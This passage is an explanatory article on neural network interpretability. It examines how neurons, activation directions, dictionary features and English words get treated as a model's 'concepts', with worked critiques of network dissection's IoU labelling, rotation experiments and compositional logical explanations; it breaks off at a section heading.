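# When neurons, dictionary features and words are mistaken for a model's concepts

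## Neurons, directions, dictionary features and words: four things that get called concepts

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, such as an image classifier or the language model behind a chatbot. The network is a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them stands for. So researchers search the network for parts that respond to something recognisable and give each part a concept label, such as "dog" for a neuron or "gender" for a direction. They then often write that the network "has" or "has learned" the concept. The concept they mean may be a single neuron, a direction in the network's activation space, an entry in a dictionary that a second network learned, or just an English word from a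 prepared list.

### Neurons and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called the layer's activations, which changes with every input. A neuron is one position in that list. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word broadly, for a single dimension of any component's output, and counts 768 neurons in one layer of the language model BERT. Many image networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. In these networks, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel, which is one filter's responses over the whole image. "Unit" is the general word for any part of a model that gives one number per input.

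We can also treat the list of activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron. How active the direction is can be calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results, which gives the projection onto the direction.

Take a layer with only two neurons. Suppose that training has left "dog" lying along one diagonal, the direction (0.71, 0.71), and "snow" along the other, (0.71, −0.71). Four photographs might then give these values:

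| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto the dog direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a carpet | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| A snowy field | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| A dog in the snow | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| An empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron is a dog neuron. Neuron 1 rises as much for snow as for dogs, and neuron 2 is zero for the dog in the snow. But the layer still encodes whether a dog is present, because the equally weighted sum of the two neurons is 4.2 whenever there is a dog and 0 whenever there is none.

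Whether there is any reason to look at single neurons depends on the layer. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, for instance by setting every negative value to zero. This sets the coordinates apart from other directions, and training may align features with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis and mostly keeps the word "neuron" for layers that have one. In other layers, the coordinates are arbitrary in principle. If you apply any invertible linear transformation to them and undo it in the weights that come next, the model behaves identically, but its individual coordinates are totally different.

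The main example of such a space is the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads that vector and adds the result of its computation back to it. At any depth, then, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The theory holds only approximately. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that the coordinates of real residual streams have some special significance, and provisionally attributes this to the training algorithm Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately.

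The arithmetic in the table depends on the linear representation hypothesis, an assumption that most of the field shares. This is the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that the projection onto a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards that concept. The strong version covers every concept that a network uses, and the weak version covers only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that concept.

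Their survey also recounts a case relevant to labels. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on move records from the board game Othello, and tested whether a linear classifier could read the board position from its activations. The classifier was only 62 to 75% accurate at telling white stones from black, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". The model had represented the board linearly all along, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than the colours the researchers tested first.

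### Polysemanticity and superposition

Neuron 1 in the table is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists have long known this phenomenon in brains as mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the observed polysemanticity. It holds that a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

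The two-neuron layer shows how the observation can hold without the hypothesis. It stores two features in two dimensions, at right angles, and turning the axes by 45 degrees would give one clean neuron for dogs and another for snow. If the same layer also has to store "car", that feature must overlap with another, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose "car" lies along the axis of neuron 2, so that a car in an empty street gives activations of (0, 4). The projection onto the dog direction is then 2.8, though there is no dog, and no rotation of the axes can remove the overlap. A later layer could remove the false dog signal by discarding every projection under 3.5, but it would then also miss the snow around a car, because a car in the snow gives (3, 1), which has a projection of only 1.4 onto the snow direction. Such misses are rare if cars and snow seldom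 appear together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn this trade-off through training alone. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparser (80% sparsity, in their measure), it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real layers have far more room for this, because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The paper leaves open how far these results carry over to real networks.

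Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, so Barez and colleagues warn against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons, as people often do. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic although there were enough of them to give every feature its own. Without superposition, a researcher who wants clean units only needs to find the right rotation. With superposition, the researcher needs more units than the layer has neurons, which is the usual argument for the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.

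The entries of that dictionary are called latents or dictionary features, and the second name tends to cause confusion. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) use "feature" for a concept that the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. Few writers make this distinction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the meanings of "feature", and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

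### What counts as a concept

The word "concept" is used even more loosely. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that its definition varies across the literature. The definitions they list include anything describable in natural language, a meaningful region of an image, and a predicate in logic.

In vision research, a concept has often been an English class name with marked pixels. The standard collection is Broden, described in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). Broden merges several annotated image datasets so that every class corresponds to an English word. If a source dataset marks a patch of pixels as "left front cat leg", Broden labels the patch "cat", "leg" and a colour, such as "black". It drops "left" and "front", so a unit that responded only to left legs could at best get the label "leg".

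Researchers who study language models usually start from groups of words. Sajjad and colleagues define a concept "loosely" as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed", gerunds or names of cities.

A concept can also be a direction. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the best-known method for finding one, the concept activation vector. To get a vector for "stripes", a researcher feeds the network striped pictures and other pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The method returns a vector for almost any two sets of pictures, and the vector takes the name the researcher gave the first set.

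Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, argue that a direction by itself does not specify an interpretable concept. Interpreters name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the name refers to a set of inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that "a concept is a set, and learning is alignment", where alignment is the overlap between a human set and the set that activates the unit. *What is Missing?* (2026) also treats a concept as a set, and separates it more bluntly from words. It defines a concept as a family of input patterns that have a common effect on a neuron but may be otherwise unrelated, and treats a phrase such as "dog snout" as a description that someone adds afterwards.

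This definition accurately describes what interpreters do, but it also means that every neuron that ever fires has a concept, and the only open question is whether people have a word for it. Zhang and colleagues accept that this makes polysemanticity relative to human vocabulary. Neuron 1, for example, counts as polysemantic because English has no word for things that are dogs or snow. The point has some support in an argument they cite from Cammarata, that neurons which look polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern that observers have failed to recognise.

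No existing definition avoids all these problems. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature". The first allows any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second requires a property that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model has discovered that chemists have not. They settled, without much conviction, on the third: properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", which need not have a human name. They set a higher bar for a feature inside the model, which must both predict the concept and make a causal difference to what the model does with it.

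Saying "this layer has the concept of a dog" may mean that a channel's active regions overlap with dog-shaped masks, that a classifier can separate dog pictures from others, or that some neuron fires on a set of inputs that happens to include dogs. A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### From a unit to a concept

What the different practices have in common is a chain of inference, and authors seldom write out all of its steps:

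1. The unit responds to these inputs.
2. A word describes these inputs.
3. So the unit means what the word means.
4. So the model has that concept and thinks with it.

Researchers always measure step 1 on a particular collection of inputs, usually with a threshold for what counts as a response. Suppose someone runs the two-neuron layer on indoor photographs, none of which contain snow. Neuron 1 outputs 3 for every dog and 0 for everything else, so it appears to be a perfect dog neuron. These measurements are correct, but the label will fail on photographs with snow.

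Step 2 is only partly measured. We can compute how well a word fits the inputs, but only for words that someone thought to try. The best of those may fit badly, or no better than a word nobody tried.

Step 3 is an assumption, and it is easy to miss because it can be built into a definition. Lee, Lanza and Wermter explain how researchers score the overlap between a filter's active regions and the pixels marked with a concept, and then write that if the score passes a threshold, "then the convolutional filter represents the concept". That conclusion adds no observation beyond the overlap score. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains what is missing by using the distinction between extension and meaning from the philosophy of language. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, while its meaning includes what follows from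 it, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Activations on a set of pictures give evidence about extension, but the same pictures fit many meanings. Räz suggests that where people see a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. In a collection of airport photographs, the two descriptions could pick out the same pixels every time.

Step 4 is also an assumption unless someone intervenes on the model. Sajjad and colleagues point out that most methods for finding a concept's neurons do not show whether those neurons matter to the model's performance. A network may carry information that no later layer uses. The claim that the model "thinks with it" needs still more evidence, because a later layer could depend on neuron 1's response to snow but not on its response to dogs.

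It therefore helps to distinguish three claims, from weakest to strongest. A unit *detects* a concept if its activity tracks the concept's presence in the input. It *represents* the concept if it carries the concept as content that can be wrong, so that a dog unit that fires in response to a wolf has made an error rather than accurately detected something broader. The model *uses* the concept if its later computation depends on the unit as a carrier of that concept, and not of something else the unit also responds to.

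## How network dissection assigns a word to a unit

Network dissection is an automatic procedure for naming the channels of an image network. Before it, researchers usually looked at the image patches that activated a channel most and wrote down what they had in common, which takes too long for a large network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead treated every channel as if it marked one kind of thing in a picture, such as all the pixels that belong to a dog. They then searched a long list of words for the one that names what the channel marks best.

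### From an activation map to a word

The words come from the Broden collection, which has 1,197 classes. They include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Most object, part and material labels apply to particular pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of the 11 colour names. The average scene class has 38 images, and the average colour has 59,250.

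For a single channel, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the channel's activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly the channel responds at each place in the picture.
2. Pool the numbers from all the maps and find the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. This is the channel's own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated picture, interpolating between grid points, and keep the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
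4. For each word, compare the unit's mask with the pixels that carry the word, and compute their intersection over union (IoU).
5. If the best IoU is above 0.04, count the channel as a detector for that word. If several words pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

In symbols, the score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where M(x) is the unit's mask on image x and L(x) is the set of pixels that carry the word. The sums leave out some of Broden, because not every source dataset has every kind of label. For "leg", only images with at least one labelled part count.

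Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting the different words assigned to its units. They call this count the number of unique detectors.

Keeping one word per unit throws away some of what the procedure has measured. The authors show a unit in the network GoogLeNet that fires on both horses and dogs, and another that fires on jets and white ellipsoids, but each can receive only one word. (Later methods build labels from several words joined by "and", "or" and "not".)

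### What a score of 0.04 means

If the unit's mask has area *u*, the concept's mask has area *c*, and their overlap has area *o*, then their union has area *u* + *c* − *o*. An IoU of 0.04 therefore means *o* = 0.04(*u* + *c* − *o*), which simplifies to *o* = (*u* + *c*)/26. If the two masks are equally large, the overlap only needs to be a thirteenth of each, or about 7.7%. Network dissection can therefore label a unit "dog" even when about 92% of the unit's strongest responses fall outside dogs and about 92% of dog pixels produce no strong response.

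The requirement changes with the size of the concept. This table assumes that the unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels:

| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Share of the unit's mask that must fall on the concept | Share that would fall there by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 19% | 2% |
| 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never pass, even if the unit fires on nothing else, and neither can one that covers less than 0.02%. These limits are only approximate for most categories, because a unit may fire more or less often in the images labelled for a category than in Broden as a whole. They hold quite well for colours, since every image has colour labels. The 11 colours share all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9%. A unit that fired exclusively on a colour that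 common would score only about 0.055, and a colour twice as common could never become a label.

The last column of the table gives the best support for the cut-off. When both masks cover 0.5% of the pixels, an overlap of 7.7% is 15 times what chance would give, so a unit that passes does have a strong preference for the concept. A low score can also come from a difference in size between the masks rather than from the unit firing in the wrong places. If dogs covered 5% of the pixels, a unit that fired only on dogs would score at most 0.1. But a strong preference is still far from a match. Even the bus and airplane units that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the paper, singles out as good detectors score just above 0.25, which means an overlap of about 40% for masks of equal size.

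Bau and colleagues also argue that their findings do not depend on the cut-off, because changing it alters the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular unit is a dog detector.

The 0.5% threshold also affects which word a unit is assigned. Suppose that horses cover 0.5% of the pixels and brown covers 9%, and that 30% of a unit's mask falls on horses and 80% on brown. The unit scores 0.18 for "horse" and 0.04 for "brown", so it is labelled "horse". With a looser threshold, the mask might cover 4% of the pixels instead of 0.5%. If 5% of this larger mask falls on horses and 50% on brown, the same unit scores 0.05 for "horse" and 0.18 for "brown", and its label changes to "brown".

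*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports this for two real units, one sensitive to paintings and the other to horses. At a loose threshold, the best label for both is "brown". The authors prefer the tight threshold because it brings out what is specific to each unit. That is reasonable for telling units apart, but less so for describing what a unit contributes to the network, since later layers receive the horse unit's weak responses to brown things along with its strong responses to horses. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs, so an account of its highest activations leaves out much of what it does.

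*Neuron Interpretation*, course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), describes a later version that keeps the top 1% of activations and replaces the human annotations with segmentations from a second network. With the same cut-off of 0.04, keeping the top 1% would raise the limit on a concept's size from 12.5% to 25% of the pixels.

### How people rated the labels

Bau and colleagues had human raters check their labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to classify scenes. Each rater saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from network dissection, and others came from people who had looked at the same kind of patches in an earlier study.

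In the first convolutional layer, conv1, raters found 37% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 82% of the human ones. In the last, conv5, the figures were 71% and 91%. These percentages cover only the units for which raters had accepted a human description, so they leave out 39 of the 96 units in conv1 and 62 of the 256 in conv5. Within conv5, the automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones for scenes (86% against 81%) but far worse for textures (39% against 96%).

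The authors attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the good descriptions. They warn that the method works "only as well as the underlying data set", since a unit that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly however clear its behaviour is. The extended version gives the example of the corner of a room, and also mentions the leg of a wooden stool, which is so much narrower than "chair" that a unit for it might not qualify as a chair detector. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists the choice of probing dataset among the factors that users of such methods commonly overlook.

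When a word is missing from the list of possible labels, the procedure may also assign a different one in its place. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the procedure chose "crosswalk". Both labels fit pictures of crosswalks, but a unit that detects horizontal lines should respond to a window blind, while one that detects crosswalks should not. The raters' check can't show which label is right in such cases, because it covers only the patches that activate a unit most.

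There is better evidence that the labels reflect real properties of the units. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures, as expected, since that network never receives colour as input. Networks trained on scenes, which contain many objects, had more object detectors than networks trained on pictures of single objects.

The evidence from retraining is more mixed. The extended version follows the 256 units of conv5 while a network trained on objects learns to classify scenes instead. The label changed for 117 of them, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. The paper reports that the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and similar colours in 18, but were similar types of object in only 13. The other 8 had no clear pattern. Training did alter these units, so their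 old labels may have been right at the time. Still, the pattern suggests that many of the units had been responding to how a thing looked at least as much as to what kind of thing it was.

A unit's label can mislead when someone uses it to explain a classifier's mistake. In one example, a classifier took a picture of gardening for one of cutting vegetables, and the authors explained that a unit "mistakes the ground as table". This explanation assumes that the unit represents tables. If it detects flat surfaces instead, it was right to fire on the ground. A modest IoU with "table" is consistent with either interpretation.

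### The rotation experiment

Perhaps the same procedure would assign a word to any direction in the layer. This was the default view at the time, because Szegedy and colleagues had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this view on the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5. They multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix, which turns every channel into a weighted sum of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it.

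After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew steadily with the angle. The extended version repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of unique detectors drops clearly in both. It also retrains the later layers from scratch on the rotated activations, without reversing the rotation first. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% for the same retraining without a rotation. So a network can classify about equally well with many nameable units or with few.

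This is good evidence that the neurons' own axes are special, but it doesn't show that each neuron is a concept. The experiment counts the different words assigned within a layer at a low cut-off, and that count can fall by 80% even if many of the original neurons had poor labels or none. More importantly, the experiment compares neurons with random directions, which are about the least promising alternative. A carefully chosen direction might do better than any neuron.

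O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues found directions of this kind in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023). Neuron 35 in a late layer of the image network Inception V3 fires strongly for apples and for sports fields. They took the 100 images that activated it most, grouped them by how similar the whole layer's activations were, and averaged the activations within each group. This produced two directions, each a mixture of many neurons. The images with the largest projections on one direction showed apples, and those with the largest projections on the other showed sports scenes. Most of the neurons they examined in that layer were polysemantic to some degree.

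### Why the neurons' axes are special

The main reason is the layer's activation function, usually ReLU, which sets each neuron's negative values to zero. Suppose two inputs give a two-neuron layer the values (1, 3) and (2, 2). ReLU changes neither. But if we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become (−1.4, 2.8) and (0, 2.8), and ReLU turns both into (0, 2.8), so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs. It therefore matters whether a rotation comes before or after the activation function.

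Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear transformations avoid the problem, meaning that a later layer can always undo them. For ReLU, these can only reorder the neurons or multiply them by positive numbers. They reasoned that neurons should lose their special status in layers that have no activation function at the output, and tested this by repeating the rotation experiment. In an ordinary ResNet-50 image network, rotation reduced the share of interpretable units, as before. In a version without the final ReLU, it made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a final activation function, the share rose. The two networks without the function had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50, with or without rotation.

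In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated a layer of a small image network before its activation function, froze the layer and retrained everything after it. Accuracy fell significantly, and when they did this to one layer after another, it fell about as much as if they had never trained those layers. Bau and colleagues saw no such drop because they rotated the activations after the activation function.

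Changing the activation function can even move the special axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using an activation function that acts along a chosen set of directions instead of along the neurons. In one network, 24 neurons had 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around some of the chosen directions, and Bird found no alignment with the neurons. At least in these networks, neurons have no inherent special status. They usually have it because engineers apply the activation function to them.

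All this encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it, and Elhage and colleagues note that features often aren't aligned even under these conditions. It also doesn't single out one correct set of neurons. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and matched each neuron in one to a neuron in the other. The matched neurons were far from behaving identically, and making the networks up to 32 times wider barely made them more alike. But *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that separately trained networks resemble each other more along their neurons than along rotated axes. The two results are compatible because the resemblance is above chance but well short of what it would be if the networks shared the same units.

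### Neurons compared with principal components

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the rotation experiment, which also used AlexNet. They call neurons "a poor basis" for their version of the network, which was trained on objects, and recommend principal components instead. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

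Dey and colleagues' evidence comes from three comparisons of principal components with neurons. In the first fully connected layer, accounting for 80% of the variance took 42 components but 2,782 neurons. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components damaged accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. In the third comparison, 22 participants saw images arranged along a component or a neuron next to a shuffled version, and chose which one showed a coherent transition. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer.

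The result of the first comparison was guaranteed, because principal components by definition capture as much variance as any equal number of perpendicular directions can. The size of the gap is still informative, because it shows how strongly the neurons' activity is correlated. The second comparison is more informative because it measures what the network loses, although removing a high-variance component also removes more of the layer's activity. The third tests whether people can see an order in the images, not whether a word fits the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses. People might easily follow a gradual change from one texture to another without having a name for it.

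The two findings are compatible. Neurons match more words than random directions do, and a few principal components summarise the layer better than a few neurons do. Neither result identifies the directions that carry the network's concepts. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) rejects principal components as concept vectors because they are chosen to minimise reconstruction error, with no requirement that they be meaningful to people.

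Principal components can also miss a simple property that is known to be there. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built an artificial layer of 28 edge filters that differed only in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they respond to. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but not angle. Independent component analysis, a related method whose directions need not be perpendicular, recovered all three. The researchers suspect that principal component analysis missed angle because its directions must be perpendicular. If so, principal components would also be a bad match for the overlapping features of superposition.

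## Labels that combine several words by logic

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced network dissection's single-word labels with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They kept the rest of the procedure, including the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score.

### How the search builds a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 image network trained to classify scenes. Their primitive concepts were 1,105 words from Broden, which they combined into formulas with OR, AND and NOT. OR merges two sets of pixels, AND keeps only the pixels they share, and NOT takes everything outside a set. Each formula picks out a set of pixels, so its IoU with the unit's mask can be computed just as for a single word.

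With the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, there are about 12 billion ways to build a three-word formula from these words, far too many to check one by one. Mu and Andreas used a beam search instead:

1. Score every single word and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of the ten with every word in the list, using each connective, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best new formulas and extend them again, up to a maximum length.

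The search skips any formula whose opening words scored too low to be among the ten, so it is fast but can miss the best formula.

Combining words gives unit 106 a broader and more accurate label than any single word does. Its best single word is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The formula "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" scores 0.12, and a ten-word formula scores 0.17. The ten-word formula adds batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

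The ten-word formula still leaves out most of what the unit does. If the two masks are the same size, an IoU of 0.17 means that 29% of the unit's strongest responses fall on the pixels the formula picks out, up from about 10% for "bullring". Across the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single words to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten words, which for equal masks is an increase in overlap from 11% to 18%. Longer formulas added little.

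La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured the overlap directly for three-word formulas in the same kind of network. On average, the share of a unit's strongest responses that fell on the label's pixels rose from 14% with a single word to 15% with a formula. The share of the label's pixels that drew a strong response rose from 15% to 18%. Mean IoU rose by a much larger proportion, from 0.05 to 0.08, which is possible because IoU is high only when both shares are reasonably large. For example, a word with shares of 30% and 5% scores 0.045, while a formula with shares of 15% and 18% scores 0.09. So part of the improvement seems to come from assembling a set of pixels of the right size rather than from capturing more of what the unit responds to.

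### Why longer formulas fit better in any case

The formulas of up to ten words include all the single words, so the best score among them can't be lower than the best single word's score. This is true of every unit, including one whose activations are noise. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that the maximum score would approach 1 if formulas could grow without limit. (In practice it would usually stop lower, because no formula can separate two pixels that carry exactly the same labels.)

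Adding a word to a low-scoring formula can easily raise its score. Suppose a formula has an IoU of *s*, and joining another word with OR adds *i* pixels inside the unit's mask and *e* pixels outside it. The intersection grows by *i*, but the union grows only by *e*, because it already contained the whole mask. The score therefore rises whenever *i*/*e* is greater than *s*, which means that more than *s*/(1 + *s*) of the added pixels must lie inside the mask. For a formula that scores 0.05, that threshold is 4.8%, so a new word raises the score even if 95% of the pixels it adds draw no strong response from the unit.

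That is still almost ten times the rate expected by chance, so a word picked at random would usually fail. But the search tries more than a thousand words at each step, and some appear in only a few dozen images, so they can reach a high rate by chance.

For AND NOT, the inequality is reversed. Excluding a word raises the score if less than *s*/(1 + *s*) of the removed pixels lie inside the mask. The formula for unit 106 scored between 0.12 and 0.17 when the search added the last few terms, so the limit was between 11% and 15%. Even if the unit responded strongly to 10% of the football-field pixels that the clause removes, 20 times its average rate, adding "NOT football field" would still raise the score. The clause therefore shows that the unit's response rate on those pixels is below the limit, but not that the unit ignores football fields.

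Some clauses add almost nothing to a formula's score. For unit 0, "reception OR work surface OR bar" scores 0.106. Adding seven more terms, including NOT desk, NOT table, NOT bottle and NOT drawer, raises the score only to 0.107. Someone reading the full formula could mistake each exclusion for a discovery about the unit.

Mu and Andreas also found that longer formulas are more distinctive. With single words, 15 units share the label "pool table". Only 42% of single-word labels belong to only one unit, compared with 97% of three-word labels. They take this as a sign that the units are much more specialised than network dissection suggests. That may be true, but with billions of formulas available, even a trivial difference between two units can give them different labels.

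### One concept, several concepts or the dataset

A long list joined by OR might describe one concept for which Broden has no word, or several concepts that happen to share a unit. Mu and Andreas tried to tell which by inspecting the images and ten-word formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 10 were narrower versions of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose words looked unrelated, although the images had something visible in common. One of these has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". In the images, Mu and Andreas saw vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate. The formula instead lists three kinds of object that tend to have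 them.

Here are some other units from the same layer:

| Unit | Best single word | Three-word formula | IoU at 1, 3 and 10 words | What Mu and Andreas saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.127, 0.133 | Fields of plants |
| 14 | boxing ring | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers | 0.038, 0.061, 0.081 | Fences, horizontal lines |
| 21 | bookcase | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063, 0.098, 0.116 | Bookcases and fire stations (polysemantic) |
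| 32 | red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 | Red things |

Unit 32 is the most troubling case, because Broden contains the right word. "Red" was the best single label, but the longer search replaced it with a list of red places that fits better but explains less. The ten-word version adds throne rooms, telephone booths and buses, and still doesn't include "red". Common colours score poorly because they cover so many pixels, and a list of particular red things avoids much of that penalty.

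The figure of 31% polysemantic therefore depends heavily on people looking at the pictures. Judged by their words alone, the vertical-rails unit and the other 27 like it would count as polysemantic, raising the total to 68 of 128, or 53%. The ten-word formula for unit 21 includes garage doors, which, like bookcases, are made of stacked horizontal panels. Another observer might have called it a stacked-panels unit and put it in the meaningful group, lowering the figure.

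Testing a unit on new pictures would give better evidence of what it detects than the words in its label or the original images. If unit 106 detects sports fields, it should respond to a cricket ground, which isn't on its list. If the rails unit detects rails, it should respond to a picket fence. Mu and Andreas ran a related test on the whole classifier by editing pictures. Pasting a cradle into a street scene could change the predicted class to "fire escape", depending on the cradle's size and position. This suggests that the network relies on something cradles and fire escapes share, but since cradles are already in the formula, the test can't show whether the unit detects vertical rails or just the three listed objects. They also turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, a class to which the non-blue-water unit contributes strongly. Several networks then predicted "grotto",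 as the NOT clause would suggest. But editing a picture affects many units at once, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

### What the best possible formula looks like

Since beam search can miss good formulas, some of the odd labels might come from the search rather than the units. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this with an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. For every unfinished formula, it computes an upper limit on the score any continuation could reach, and discards the formula if another is sure to beat that limit. For three-word formulas over the Broden labels, this took about as long as an ordinary beam search, roughly an hour and a half per unit.

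The two searches disagreed for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a third image network, DenseNet-161. These figures apply when annotations overlap, as they do in Broden, where a pixel can be both "table" and "white". In about three quarters or more of the disagreements, the two formulas contained different words. But the scores hardly changed. For the ResNet-18 units where the searches disagreed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

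This suggests that beam search is a sound way to measure fit, but not that the labels are reliable. If two formulas with different words differ by 0.004 in score, the choice between them could easily depend on which images are in the dataset. In the method's defence, many of these units had no good label to begin with. The beam-search formulas for these DenseNet units averaged 0.039, just under the cut-off that network dissection uses.

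In some cases, the formulas from the two searches had the same score. Beam search gave one unit the label "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search gave it "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula implies that the unit shouldn't respond to a ball pit in a dining room, and the second implies that it should. No image in the dataset contains both, so the formulas pick out exactly the same pixels, and the measurements of the unit can't show which is right. La Rosa and Gilpin call the exclusion of dining rooms "unverified" for ball pits and prefer the second formula, but its prediction is also untested.

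### Formulas for weaker activations

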